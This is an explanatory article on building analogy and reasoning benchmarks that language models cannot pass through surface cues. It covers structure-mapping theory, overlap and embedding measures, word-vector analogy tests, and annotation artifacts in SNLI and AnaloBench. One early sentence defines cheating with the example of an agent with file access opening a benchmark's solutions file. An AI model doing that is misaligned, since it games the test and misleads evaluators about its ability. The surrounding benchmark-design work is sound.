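# How to design analogy and reasoning benchmarks that language models cannot solve by surface similarity

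## Surface similarity, relational similarity and shortcuts

Researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, to measure what a language model can do and to compare it with other models. Each question, together with any answer options, is called an item. In an analogy benchmark, the model may have to match a pair of words with another pair that has the same relation, or read a short story and choose which of two others is analogous to it. In other reasoning benchmarks, the model must draw a conclusion that follows from a text, sometimes with the help of common knowledge. The score is usually the share of correct answers, and readers take it as a measure of the ability named in the benchmark's title.

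A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a benchmark without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, if the right option in a story benchmark nearly always shares more words with the query than the wrong option does, a program can score well just by counting shared words and picking the option with more. The feature that the rule depends on, here the number of shared words, is a surface cue. An option's topic, length and position in the list can also be surface cues.

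Shortcuts, contamination and cheating are different problems that need different remedies. Contamination means that the test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, so the model can reproduce answers from training. Cheating means that the model gets the answer key during the test, for instance when an agent with file access opens the solutions file. Securing the answer key prevents only cheating. New items written by the same people with the same habits will expose contamination, but a shortcut will work on them as well as it did on the old items.

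The causes are harder to distinguish using scores alone. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025) describes a dispute over whether GPT models reason by analogy. A key question in that dispute is whether the models simply had the answers in their training data. If scores fall on altered problems, the models may have memorized the original answers, but they may equally have used a rule that happened to work on the original wording.

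In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A shortcut lowers construct validity because a high score no longer separates solvers who have the ability from those who don't. This happens even if the answer key has no errors and no model has seen the items before. The benchmark may still be a decent measure of something else, such as vocabulary.

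### Structure-mapping theory

Explaining what a word-counting program misses requires an account of what an analogy is. Most story-analogy benchmarks use the one in *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983). Gentner starts from the observation that the number of features two things share explains plain similarity reasonably well but analogy badly. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but this doesn't strengthen the analogy. In arithmetic, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although by most accounts 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

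Gentner addressed this by sorting features by their logical form. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as LARGE(x). A relation takes two or more objects, as in COLLIDE(x, y). Relations can also connect whole statements, and she calls these higher-order relations. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that one collision causes another. To understand "the atom is like the solar system", a person pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet, drops attributes such as the sun's yellow color, and applies the relations from the solar system to the atom.

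Some relations are also left out of the analogy. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only "more massive than" carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this by systematicity, which is people's preference for relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Mass is connected to attraction, distance and orbit, so that a change in one forces a change in others, while temperature is not part of that system.

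Two questions, whether the objects are alike and whether the relations are, then yield four kinds of match.

| Kind of match | Attributes in common | Relations in common | Example from Gentner | Name in story benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | many | many | another star system and our solar system | near analogy |
| Analogy | few | many | the hydrogen atom and the solar system | far analogy |
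| Mere appearance | many | few | a sunflower and the sun | near disanalogy |
| Anomaly | few | few | coffee and the solar system | far disanalogy |

The names in the last column come from *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of analogies between short narratives. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) defines a near analogy as one between similar domains and a far analogy as one between disparate domains. Surface similarity is likeness in words, topics, characters or settings, and relational similarity is likeness in how the parts of each situation connect, whatever the parts are.

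Gentner gave mere appearance a single paragraph and set it aside because such matches explain little. It may be the most useful of the four types for test design, because a solver that relies on surface similarity will choose a mere-appearance match, while one that maps relations should not.

The boundaries between the table's categories are less sharp than they look. Gentner treats the step from analogy to literal similarity as a continuum, so labeling an item "far" means choosing a cutoff, and it helps to express that cutoff as a number.

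### Two measures of surface similarity

Lexical overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common. The usual formula is the Jaccard index. Take the set A of content words in one text and the set B in the other, leaving out words like "the" and "and", and divide the number of words in both sets by the number of words in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result runs from 0 (no common word) to 1 (the same set of words).

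Embedding similarity relies on a model that turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The story collection *STORYANALOGY* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) pairs "The virus invades cells and DNAs are damaged" with the analogue "A burglar breaks into the house and smashes the valuables inside." The two sentences share no content words, so their overlap is 0. A lookalike invented for this example, "The virus leaves the cells and the DNAs are repaired," shares *virus*, *cells* and *DNAs* with the virus sentence. Together those two sentences contain seven different content words, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. A program that picks the option with the higher overlap picks the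 lookalike, even though it reverses both the invasion and the damage.

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) allows an analogy to rest on any consistent transformation of one set of relations into another, and cites the Black Mass, a systematic reversal of the Catholic ritual. By that standard, a wrong answer produced by reversing every verb still has some relational similarity. The lookalike, for example, keeps some structure because entering does harm and leaving goes with repair. The burglar sentence is still the better match, because its relations correspond without reversal.

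Neither the Jaccard index nor the cosine measures only surface similarity, and the Jaccard index also misses some of it. The index depends on small choices of method. If the lookalike uses "cell" instead of "cells" and words are not reduced to their stems, the overlap drops from 0.43 to 0.25. The index also misses synonyms. A story about a hawk and a hunter is plainly similar on the surface to one about an eagle and a sportsman, but those words add nothing to the overlap. A cosine can register that similarity. However, a model computes an embedding from the whole text, including the verbs, so a high cosine may partly reflect shared relations. These different weaknesses are a reason to report both measures.

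### What people recall and what they judge sound

Experiments on memory for stories show that people perform considerably worse when the subject matter changes, which would not happen if they mapped relations exactly as the theory describes.

Gick and Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would leave it unharmed. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Without help, 8% of 50 students found it. Other students first read a story about a general who must take a fortress when every road to it has mines that a large force would set off. He splits his army into small groups, which converge along different roads. Of the 47 students who were told to use this story as a hint and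 could reread it, 76% gave at least a partial version of the ray solution.

In a later experiment, the students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly as an exercise in recall, and then turned to the doctor's problem. One group read an extra sentence saying that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of its 12 students found the solution. Without that sentence, 3 of 15 did, and two of those three gave only partial solutions and reported that they had not considered using the stories. Both groups had recalled the fortress story about equally well, so most students without the hint failed because they did not notice that the story applied.

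Gick and Holyoak used small groups and a single target problem, and they advise caution in generalising. They also included no story that resembled the problem only on the surface, such as one about another doctor with a different kind of problem. The results therefore show that shared relations often fail to bring a story to mind, but not what does.

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, filled that gap by varying the kinds of similarity separately. In one of their stories, Karla, an old hawk, sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots and misses, she offers him some of her feathers, and in gratitude he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The analogue replaces the animals and arrows with countries and missiles: a small country survives a badly aimed attack, offers to sell its neighbour the computers it wants, and gets a promise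 of peace. The surface match keeps a bird and a hunter but changes the plot: an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers, and he later shoots her with a bolt that carries them. The researchers mostly used synonyms to keep students from simply recognising words.

In their second experiment, 36 students read 20 such stories mixed with 12 fillers. A week later they read 20 new stories and wrote down any of the earlier ones that came to mind. Separate groups rated how similar the two stories in each match were and how sound the match was, meaning how well one could predict the second story from the first.

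| What the new story has in common with the old one | Old story recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) | Similarity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and plot | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Characters and events | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Events and plot (the analogue) | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Events only | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Recall depended mainly on shared characters, while judgments of soundness depended on shared plot. Common characters raised recall by 44 percentage points, and a common plot raised it by about three, which was not significant. People rated the analogues as more similar than the surface matches but recalled them far less often, so they were not simply recalling whatever was most similar overall.

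The students had stored the plots as well as the characters. In a further experiment, participants saw two candidates side by side, both with the right sort of characters but only one with the right plot, and they chose the one with the right plot 82% of the time. A second group, given analogues without familiar characters, did no better than chance.

Researchers still dispute how general the recall result is. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020), in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, ran three experiments in which a shared plot prompted recall of a story more often than shared surface features did. Minervino, in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, again found the older pattern, using surface matches that shared objects and events with the target but not its structure. In a study of remembered films, described in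 Gentner's encyclopedia entry, 70% of participants used a relevant film in an argument when it looked like the case at hand and 30% when it did not, a smaller gap than in the 1993 experiments. A review of about a hundred studies by Raynal and Sander offers a way the findings may fit together. According to *Content or form?*, the University of Geneva's press release on the review, people recall by structure when a familiar category such as "making an excuse" fits the situation, and by surface features otherwise. The 1993 result would then be a strong tendency for plots without a ready-made name, and it seems to me that at least this much holds despite the dispute.

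People also rely on surface similarity, so a model's score on an analogy test means little without a human score for comparison. People recall analogies by surface similarity but judge them largely by relations when they can see both texts, so the right comparison depends on the test's format. A multiple-choice item shows all its options at once and resembles the soundness ratings, where people did well. A task that asks for an analogy from memory resembles the recall test, where they mostly failed. Even when everything is in view, people find near analogies easier than far ones, as Petersen and colleagues note. A model that does worse on far items than on near ones may only be showing the same pattern, so the useful measure is how much more its score drops than theirs on the same items. The model and the people also need the same instructions. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, 3 of 15 participants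 succeeded without a hint, while 11 of 12 succeeded with a one-sentence hint.

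## Word analogies that the nearest word solves

The shortest analogy items have four words, one of them missing, as in "man is to woman as king is to what?" Researchers write this as a : b :: c : ?, and call the missing word, here *queen*, d. In 1973 the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed treating words as points in a mental space. A step from *king* with the same length and direction as the step from *man* to *woman* should then end at *queen*, so that the four points form a parallelogram. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) recount in *Parallelograms revisited* that the idea worked well on a small set of animal words and then attracted little attention.

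It came back in 2013 with word embeddings. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn a vector for each word from the words that occur near it in large collections of text, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Nobody trains these programs on analogies, yet arithmetic on their vectors solves many. The vector-offset method takes the vector of b, subtracts a, adds c, and picks the word closest to the result:

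d = the word x, other than a, b and c, with the highest cos(x, b − a + c)

Related words often have vectors close to each other, so the nearest word to c is a far better guess than a random one. A random guess from a vocabulary of many thousands of words is almost never right, so comparing a score of 60% with random guessing makes it look like stronger evidence that the vectors encode relations than it is.

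### When the offset does nothing

Suppose a vocabulary has these invented two-dimensional vectors: *banana* (10, 2), *bananas* (10, 3), *dog* (3, 10), *dogs* (4, 10), *wolf* (1, 10) and *leash* (6, 10). The item is banana : bananas :: dog : ?. The step from *banana* to *bananas* is (0, 1), so the method adds that to *dog* to get (3, 11) and searches for the closest word.

| Word | Cosine with (3, 11), the offset method | Cosine with (3, 10), *dog* alone | Cosine with (3, 9), the step reversed |
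|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* (excluded) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| *dogs* | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| *wolf* | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.975 |
| *leash* | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.976 |

*Dog* is closest to the computed vector, and the method chooses *dogs* only because it excludes the given words. It would also choose *dogs* if it ignored *banana* and *bananas*, or subtracted the step between them instead of adding it. The item counts as solved even though these vectors have no common step for the plural. The step from *banana* to *bananas* is (0, 1), which is at a right angle to the step from *dog* to *dogs*, (1, 0).

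A little algebra separates the two influences. For vectors of length 1, the method ranks each candidate x by x · (c + b − a), which equals

x · c + c · (b − a) + (x − c) · (b − a)

The first term, x · c, measures how near x is to c. The middle term, c · (b − a), is the same for every candidate. The last term, (x − c) · (b − a), measures how well the step from c to x matches the step from a to b. If c were allowed as an answer, x could beat it only when (x − c) · (b − a) > 1 − x · c, meaning the match between the steps outweighs the distance from c. According to *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), which breaks the score down this way, the steps in real word vectors are not similar enough for x to beat c.

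### Solvers that ignore part of the item

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how well solvers could do by nearness alone on the Google analogy test set, then the standard test of word embeddings. One solver ignored the first pair, a and b, and returned the nearest neighbour of c. Another ignored only a and returned the word closest to b and c together. Both are partial-input baselines, which are solvers that use too little of an item to apply the intended skill.

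On plurals, the nearest neighbour of c was the right answer 70% of the time. A solver that took the step in the opposite direction, as in the right-hand column above, still got 45%. When Linzen allowed any word as an answer, including the given ones, the method returned c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. Linzen notes that a person would also avoid repeating a given word, but the exclusion rule then accounts for some of the accuracy credited to the vectors.

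The offset beat these baselines on every relation. In the main set of vectors, it scored 60% overall, against 24% for the nearest neighbour and 31% for the solver that ignored a. The margin depended on the vectors. With vectors trained on two words of context on each side, the offset scored 53% and the nearest neighbour 11%. With vectors trained on ten words, they scored 58% and 25%. The margin over the baseline is better evidence of consistent offsets than the raw score, and it was larger for the two-word vectors (42 points against 33), even though the ten-word vectors scored higher.

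Linzen also reversed the items, so that debug : debugging :: scream : ? became debugging : debug :: screaming : ?. The reversed item uses the same offset with the sign changed, so accuracy should stay the same if the test measures only offsets. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 90% to 53% on well-known capitals. Across relations, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline. The largest fall, from 69% to 17% on US cities and their states, is weaker evidence, because a state has many cities and the answer key accepts only one.

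### The Google test set and BATS

The Google set has 19,544 items but only 14 relations. Nine are grammatical, such as adjective to adverb. Of the other five, two link capitals to countries (one covers common capitals, the other all capitals), and the rest link countries to currencies, US cities to states, and male words to female ones. Researchers build such sets by listing word pairs for each relation and combining every pair with every other (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017, *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*), so 23 capitals give 23 × 22 = 506 items. Items about capitals and US cities make up 38% of the whole set, so a few relations largely determine the overall score.

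BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set of 2016, has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which combine into 98,000 analogy questions. The relations are divided equally among inflection, derivation (forming one word from another), lexicographic relations such as synonymy, and encyclopedic facts. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, ran the offset method on BATS with GloVe vectors.

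| Type of relation | Example | Correct, given words excluded | Correct, given words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Encyclopedic | Athens : Greece | 26.3% | 10.8% |
| Lexicographic | sofa : couch | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Derivation | bake : baker | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| All | | 26.1% | 6.0% |

At the time, word embeddings scored between 40% and 75% on the Google set. The new relations brought the score down because their answers are often far from c. The method found the right answer 1.3% of the time when the answer's cosine with c was below 0.1, 17.3% when it was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 85.5% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9.

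These figures pool all 40 relations, and inflections may be easier for reasons other than closeness. A smaller comparison by Rogers and colleagues avoids that problem by keeping the target the same. They gave *marry* and one of ten other pairs, such as tell : retell, and asked for *remarry*. Only apply : reapply produced it. The other nine produced *fiancée*, *betrothed*, *eloped*, *marries* or *marrying*, although any English speaker who noticed the prefix would get all ten right. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* never changed, so the offsets must differ from verb to verb.

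Accuracy still depended on closeness with a better solver. Rogers and colleagues also tried a method that learns from many examples what kind of word the answer should be, then searches for such a word near c. It reached 44.3% on BATS and needed no exclusion rule, but its accuracy ranged from 1.8% on the most distant answers to 88.5% on close ones.

BATS items have the same form as Google's, and the nearest word still solves many of the inflections. But because BATS balances its types of relation, a reader can compare scores across them and see where choosing the nearest word works. A single average over all 40 relations hides these differences.

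The format also rules out some correct answers and scores others as wrong. Excluding the given words from the possible answers makes snow : white :: sugar : ? impossible to solve, because the answer is *white*. In apricot : stone :: trumpet : ?, an example from Newman-Griffis and colleagues, the listed answer is *mouthpiece*, but a valve is also part of a trumpet. BATS accepts several answers for some items, though no list could cover every defensible one.

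### People also answer with nearby words

Peterson and colleagues tested whether the parallelogram describes human answers by comparing it with an older rule based only on nearness. Under that rule, if b is closer to a than c is, the answer is a word near c; otherwise, it is a word near b. The parallelogram predicted people's most common answers relatively well, but the nearness rule generally predicted the full spread of answers better.

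This could mean that the parallelogram is a bad account of analogy, or that people often produce bad analogies. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and had 390 people rate how well a large sample of the human and model answers preserved the relation.

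Nearness to c still predicted the full range of answers best. When each rule ranked the whole vocabulary, the top 0.1% by nearness to c contained 84% of human answers and 89% of the models', compared with 78% and 86% for the parallelogram. At the very top of the rankings, however, the parallelogram captured more answers.

Raters scored answers from five of the six models higher than people's answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models' lead was larger on items where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, and smaller where their answers were closer to c. The lead disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, so it came mainly from the uncommon, weak answers that people gave and the models avoided. There is little sign that the models compute offsets internally, because the geometry of GloVe's vectors predicted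 the ratings better than the geometry of the models' own vectors did.

Nearness to c predicts which words people and models produce, while fit with the relation predicts which words people judge to be good. An answer key made from common human completions would therefore partly reward nearness. Dropping every item with a nearby answer wouldn't solve this, because good answers are often close to c for good reasons. For example, *queen* preserves the relation and is also a royal word, like *king*. It makes more sense to offer wrong answers that are as close to c as the right one.

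### Items with chosen options

Analogy questions on the SAT, the US college admission test, included wrong options that resemble the question pair long before anyone tried the questions on a computer. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues, 2021) tests language models on 374 analogy problems, most of them from the SAT. In one problem, the solver has to match word:language with paint:portrait, poetry:rhythm, note:music, tale:story or week:year. The answer is note:music. Tale:story is closer in topic, and week:year also pairs a part with a whole, so neither topic nor the broad part-whole relation is enough to identify the answer.

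Ushio and colleagues also made the Google and BATS items multiple choice. For the pair Paris : France, the wrong options were of the type Rome : Oslo, Germany : Canada and Argentina : peso. A solver can reject all three by looking for a city followed by a country. According to the summary in *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?* (Petersen and van der Plas, 2023), the best accuracy was 96.6% on Google and 81.2% on BATS, but under 60% on the tests written for people. Adding options did not by itself fix the Google and BATS items. The SAT items were harder at least partly because their writers chose tempting wrong answers, though the items also have more difficult vocabulary and relations.

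The SAT items no longer separate strong models from people. In *From Prototypical to Relational*, Das and Balke (2025) found that GPT-4 scored well above the human level on them. Researchers have used this collection since 2003, so contamination may have contributed to that score.

### Mappings between distant domains

Another fix is to use far analogies, which link dissimilar domains. SCAN, the dataset from *Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* (2022), contains 449 analogy instances grouped into larger mappings. In the mapping from argument to war, a debater corresponds to a combatant, a topic to a battleground, and a claim to a position. For the item argument : war :: debater : ?, the words closest to *debater* are probably about debating, so choosing the nearest word would not give *combatant*.

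The SCAN paper scored models by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right word is the model's top guess, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.207 on BATS and 0.044 on SCAN. After training on part of BATS, it scored 0.592 on BATS items it had not seen, but only 0.019 on SCAN. GPT-2 and a multilingual version of BERT showed the same pattern. Training on BATS did not help the models map one domain onto another.

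The SCAN scores were close to zero from the start, so the further fall means little by itself. The contrast with the large gain on BATS is more informative, but it is better evidence about BATS than about current models, which are far stronger than the ones tested. Many of SCAN's metaphors are well known in linguistics, so a newer model may solve them by recalling metaphors such as "argument is war" from its training data.

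### Items in which every option fits

Das and Balke removed plainly wrong options. In each of their 1,210 items, all four options share at least one relation with the given pair. For Washington : United States of America, the options are Seoul, Moroni, Kingstown and Ottawa, each paired with its country. All four are capitals, so recognising that relation is not enough to identify the answer.

To decide which option is best, Das and Balke collected 584 word pairs and had GPT-4.1 list the relations in each from Wikipedia sentences that mention both words. After manual filtering, pairs had between five and six relations on average. London, for instance, is England's capital, its largest city and its financial centre. GPT-4.1 repeatedly picked the most and the least important relation from small groups. A relation's score is the probability of being picked as most important, minus the probability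 of being picked as least important, plus a constant that keeps the total positive. One measure of how well an option fits adds up the scores of the relations the option shares with the given pair. Two others use the similarity of the contexts and how typical the pair is.

The models' choices agreed better with typicality and context than with shared relations. In the Washington item, GPT-4.1 chose Ottawa, the most typical option, although Seoul scored higher on shared relations. Das and Balke conclude that models rely on shallow associations.

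That conclusion depends on the answer key being right, and the Washington item gives some reason to doubt that it is. Seoul is its country's largest city, but neither Washington nor Ottawa is, so Ottawa is arguably the better relational match. The scoring rule may also introduce a new surface cue. Every shared relation raises the score, which favors pairs with long lists of relations, and Wikipedia probably yields longer lists for famous pairs. Das and Balke checked GPT-4.1's rankings against seven experts and found closer agreement (0.79) than for crowd workers (0.56), but they used only 12 pairs, all countries and capitals.

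### Sentence analogies made by substitution

Researchers have also used word analogies to build sentence analogies, which had the same faults. In *Transformer-based hierarchical attention models for solving analogy puzzles*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined an earlier set of 5,607 sentence analogies, produced by solving word analogies automatically and choosing the closest real sentence. In 2,362 of them, only the form changed, such as from *'ll* to *will*. Another 2,942 were unacceptable as analogies, including one based on nap : beard :: boyfriend : girlfriend. The remaining 303 were usable, some only after small corrections.

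Yan and colleagues' replacement has 22,161 analogies. They took a sentence containing a word from the Google set's family or capital pairs, and translated it into Chinese and back to get a paraphrase. They then swapped the word in both versions, for example *she* for *he*. This method guarantees the relation but leaves an obvious shortcut, because the solver sees three of the four sentences and the missing one is the third with one or two words changed. In one item, the third sentence is "She couldn't bear the moonlight or the darkness", and the answer differs only in the first word, so a program can produce it by copying the sentence and swapping the pronoun, without understanding the rest.

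The choice of set also reversed the ranking of models. A solver that applies the offset formula to whole sentences got 82.2% right on the old set and 27.6% on the new one. The architecture that Yan and colleagues designed for the task went from 63.5% to 86.8%. Some of that gain came from more training data, but with the new set cut to 5,607 analogies, the architecture still led 71.3% to 12.3%.

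## Instructions for item writers and checks by reviewers

Automatic word swaps produced sentence analogies whose answers a program could nearly copy from the question. Benchmark authors can avoid this by having people write each item. But people who write hundreds of similar items develop habits, which their instructions can encourage. A surface cue that enters a benchmark through these habits is called an annotation artifact.

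Researchers have studied these artifacts most closely in natural language inference, a task in which the solver reads a premise and labels a second sentence, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it leaves it open. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in 2015, researchers showed photo captions to paid online crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

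### Habits of the SNLI writers

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers had a few quick ways of writing each kind of sentence. They noticed several of the same patterns in the example in the workers' guidelines, which was about two dogs running through a field.

| Label | Hypothesis in the guidelines | Habits of the writers | Typical words |
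|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | use a more general noun; drop numbers and gender | *animal*, *instrument*, *outdoors* |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | add a purpose, a cause or a description | *tall*, *sad*, *favorite*, *because* |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | negate something; name an incompatible activity | *nobody*, *no*, *never*, *sleeping* |

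To find the typical words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

A word with no connection to the label scores 0. If the three labels are equally common, a word that appears only in contradictions scores log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers added 100 to every count so that rare words would not dominate the list.

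A simple program can label 67% of the corpus's hypotheses correctly without seeing the premise, by combining cues from word choice and length. None of the five words most typical of contradictions appears in more than 3.2% of them, but there are many such words. Length also helps, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some writers apparently made entailments just by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailments contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

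Gururangan and colleagues think the example in the guidelines probably primed the writers. It contains *animals* and *outdoors*, leaves out the number of dogs, and gives the puppies a purpose. However, it has no negation, so the writers probably started using negation on their own. The captions also influenced them. Many of the photos were of dogs, which would explain why *cat* is another sign of a contradiction.

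Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing words that give away a label across all the labels. Rejecting items that contain such a word isn't enough. If reviewers threw out every contradiction containing *no*, the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

### Instruction bias

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied whether the instructions given to workers influenced the questions they wrote for 14 English benchmarks, most of them for question answering. For each benchmark, they found the most common wording pattern in the sample questions shown to workers. On average, 73% of the sample questions and 61% of the questions in the finished benchmark followed that pattern.

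In MC-TACO, a benchmark of common sense about time, all three sample questions on duration given to workers began with "how long did". In the test set, 88% of the duration questions used "how long" with some auxiliary verb. In Quoref, a reading benchmark, 36% of the sample questions asked for the name of a person or thing, and the share rose to 60% in the test set. In five of the benchmarks, including Quoref, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the samples. Those five had relatively many sample questions, so adding more samples isn't enough to prevent this if they are alike.

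"How long" is also the normal way to ask about duration, and some of the other patterns, such as *what* followed by an auxiliary verb, are so broad that they would be common under any instructions. To separate the effect of the examples from ordinary usage, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions from the original instructions, with and without the examples. With examples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without. The name pattern appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. The students also used about twice as many different patterns without examples. The trial was small and its participants were not crowd workers, but it is better evidence that examples cause the repetition than the match between guidelines and finished items.

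The repetition that Parmar and colleagues found makes the test narrower than its name suggests. Unlike *nobody* in SNLI, which points to a label, a repeated phrase such as "how long" doesn't reveal the answer, but a model trained on such questions may not cope with others. In DROP, a reading benchmark that requires arithmetic, most questions ask how many yards, points, field goals or touchdowns there were. A model trained only on questions of that form scored 75.7 on more of them and 31.8 on the rest. When trained on all kinds of questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9.

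Across seven benchmarks, small models trained on all the data still scored slightly higher on questions with the pattern than on those without it (56.4 against 52.4). For larger models, the difference was only 1.4 points. Question difficulty may explain part of these differences. An analogy benchmark could become narrow in the same way if all its sample items relied on one relation, such as a cause that defeats itself.

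### Items written by language models

Language models given the same instructions show even stronger writing habits than the SNLI workers did. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the SNLI workers' instructions and had each model write hypotheses for about a third of the captions. For "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 wrote "People are outdoors" as the entailment and "Two women are swimming in a pool" as the contradiction.

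GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, which is over a fifth of them if the labels are equally common. Mistral wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses identified the label in 86% to 96% of the model-written items, compared with 72% of the human-written ones.

Some of the words that signaled a label came from the prompt. *Sitting* and *couch*, both from the example contradiction in the guidelines, predicted contradiction in Mistral's items, and *catch* predicted neutral hypotheses in Llama's. The models also shared habits with the human writers, such as using general nouns for entailments and adding intentions for neutral sentences.

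The cue is visible only when somebody counts phrases across the whole set, not when reviewers read items one at a time. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's items by hand and agreed with 94% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI. They agreed with every contradiction label. Swimming in a pool is incompatible with hiking, so a reviewer who sees that item alone has no reason to reject it. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their sentences more, but the same count would show whether they do.

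### How AnaloBench was built

The rules for AnaloBench, a benchmark of story analogies, address shared wording directly. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ANALOBENCH*, first tried to collect analogies from crowd workers on two platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, but found their quality too low. They don't describe what went wrong, or how much training the workers had. Four of the researchers then wrote the items themselves, accepting a smaller benchmark in exchange for better analogies. They worked as follows:

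1. The writer receives a random source sentence, either a dictionary example of an idiom or a highly rated metaphor from an existing collection.
2. The writer also gets three random words and has to work them into a new sentence that is analogous to the source.
3. The new sentence must avoid the topic and the words of the source.
4. A separate reviewer checks that the pair is clear and accurate and makes effective use of analogy.
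5. The researchers join pairs that have a sentence in common into clusters, inspect each cluster by hand, and merge clusters that rest on the same relation.
6. GPT-4 expands each sentence into one story of about 10 sentences and another of about 30.

The result is 340 short stories in 47 clusters of about seven. In a typical item, the model reads one story and chooses the most analogous of four others. Only the right option comes from the same cluster as the first story.

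The random words probably help because a writer who only has to avoid the source's topic can keep returning to a few favorite topics. Ye and colleagues found in a pilot that the words led to more creative sentences, but they give no numbers. If one of the four writers has a recognizable style, it will run through a large part of the benchmark.

### The rule against shared words, tested on one item

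One published item pairs the query "You can't pour from an empty cup" with the correct answer "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". The two sentences share no content words, and cups and trees are unrelated topics, so the writer followed the rule.

But both sentences are negative, both use *can*, and both sound like proverbs. The overlap measure doesn't capture these similarities because it leaves out words like *can* and *not*. The table below counts every word, treating *can't* and *cannot* as *can* plus *not*.

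| Option | Overlap, content words only | Overlap, all words |
|---|---|---|
| A fallen tree cannot provide shade (right) | 0 | 0.15 |
| All that glitters is not gold | 0 | 0.08 |
| After letting off his rage he sat down like a lamb | 0 | 0 |
| A succession of waves battered the rock | 0 | 0 |

A program that counts all words therefore solves this item. If the options did not include the other negative proverb, a program could solve it just by looking for any negation.

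One item can't show how often this works. The same cluster contains "It's hard to love with a broken heart", which has no negation and no word in common with the cup sentence. In another cluster, "He danced off his sugar high then promptly fell asleep" shares *he*, *his* and *off* with the sentence about rage, but no words with "The weather finally became pleasant following the stormy week". Two of these four pairs have matching function words, but four pairs are far too few to estimate a rate for the whole benchmark.

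A pair can also have similar topics without any shared words. In another pair, one person takes the car on a mild day to avoid getting sick, and another uses oven mitts because a cake will be hot. Both are about temperature and protecting one's body.

Ye and colleagues published no figure for overlap or embedding similarity, so readers can't tell from the paper how well the rule worked. The reviewer's criteria don't mention wording either. Computing the overlap between each story and its four options, with and without function words, would take little effort for a set of this size.

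### Is analogy transitive?

Ye and colleagues treat analogy as transitive when they join pairs into clusters. If A is analogous to B and B to C, they count A as analogous to C. This inference holds if the same relation connects all three, but it can fail when B shares one relation with A and a different one with C.

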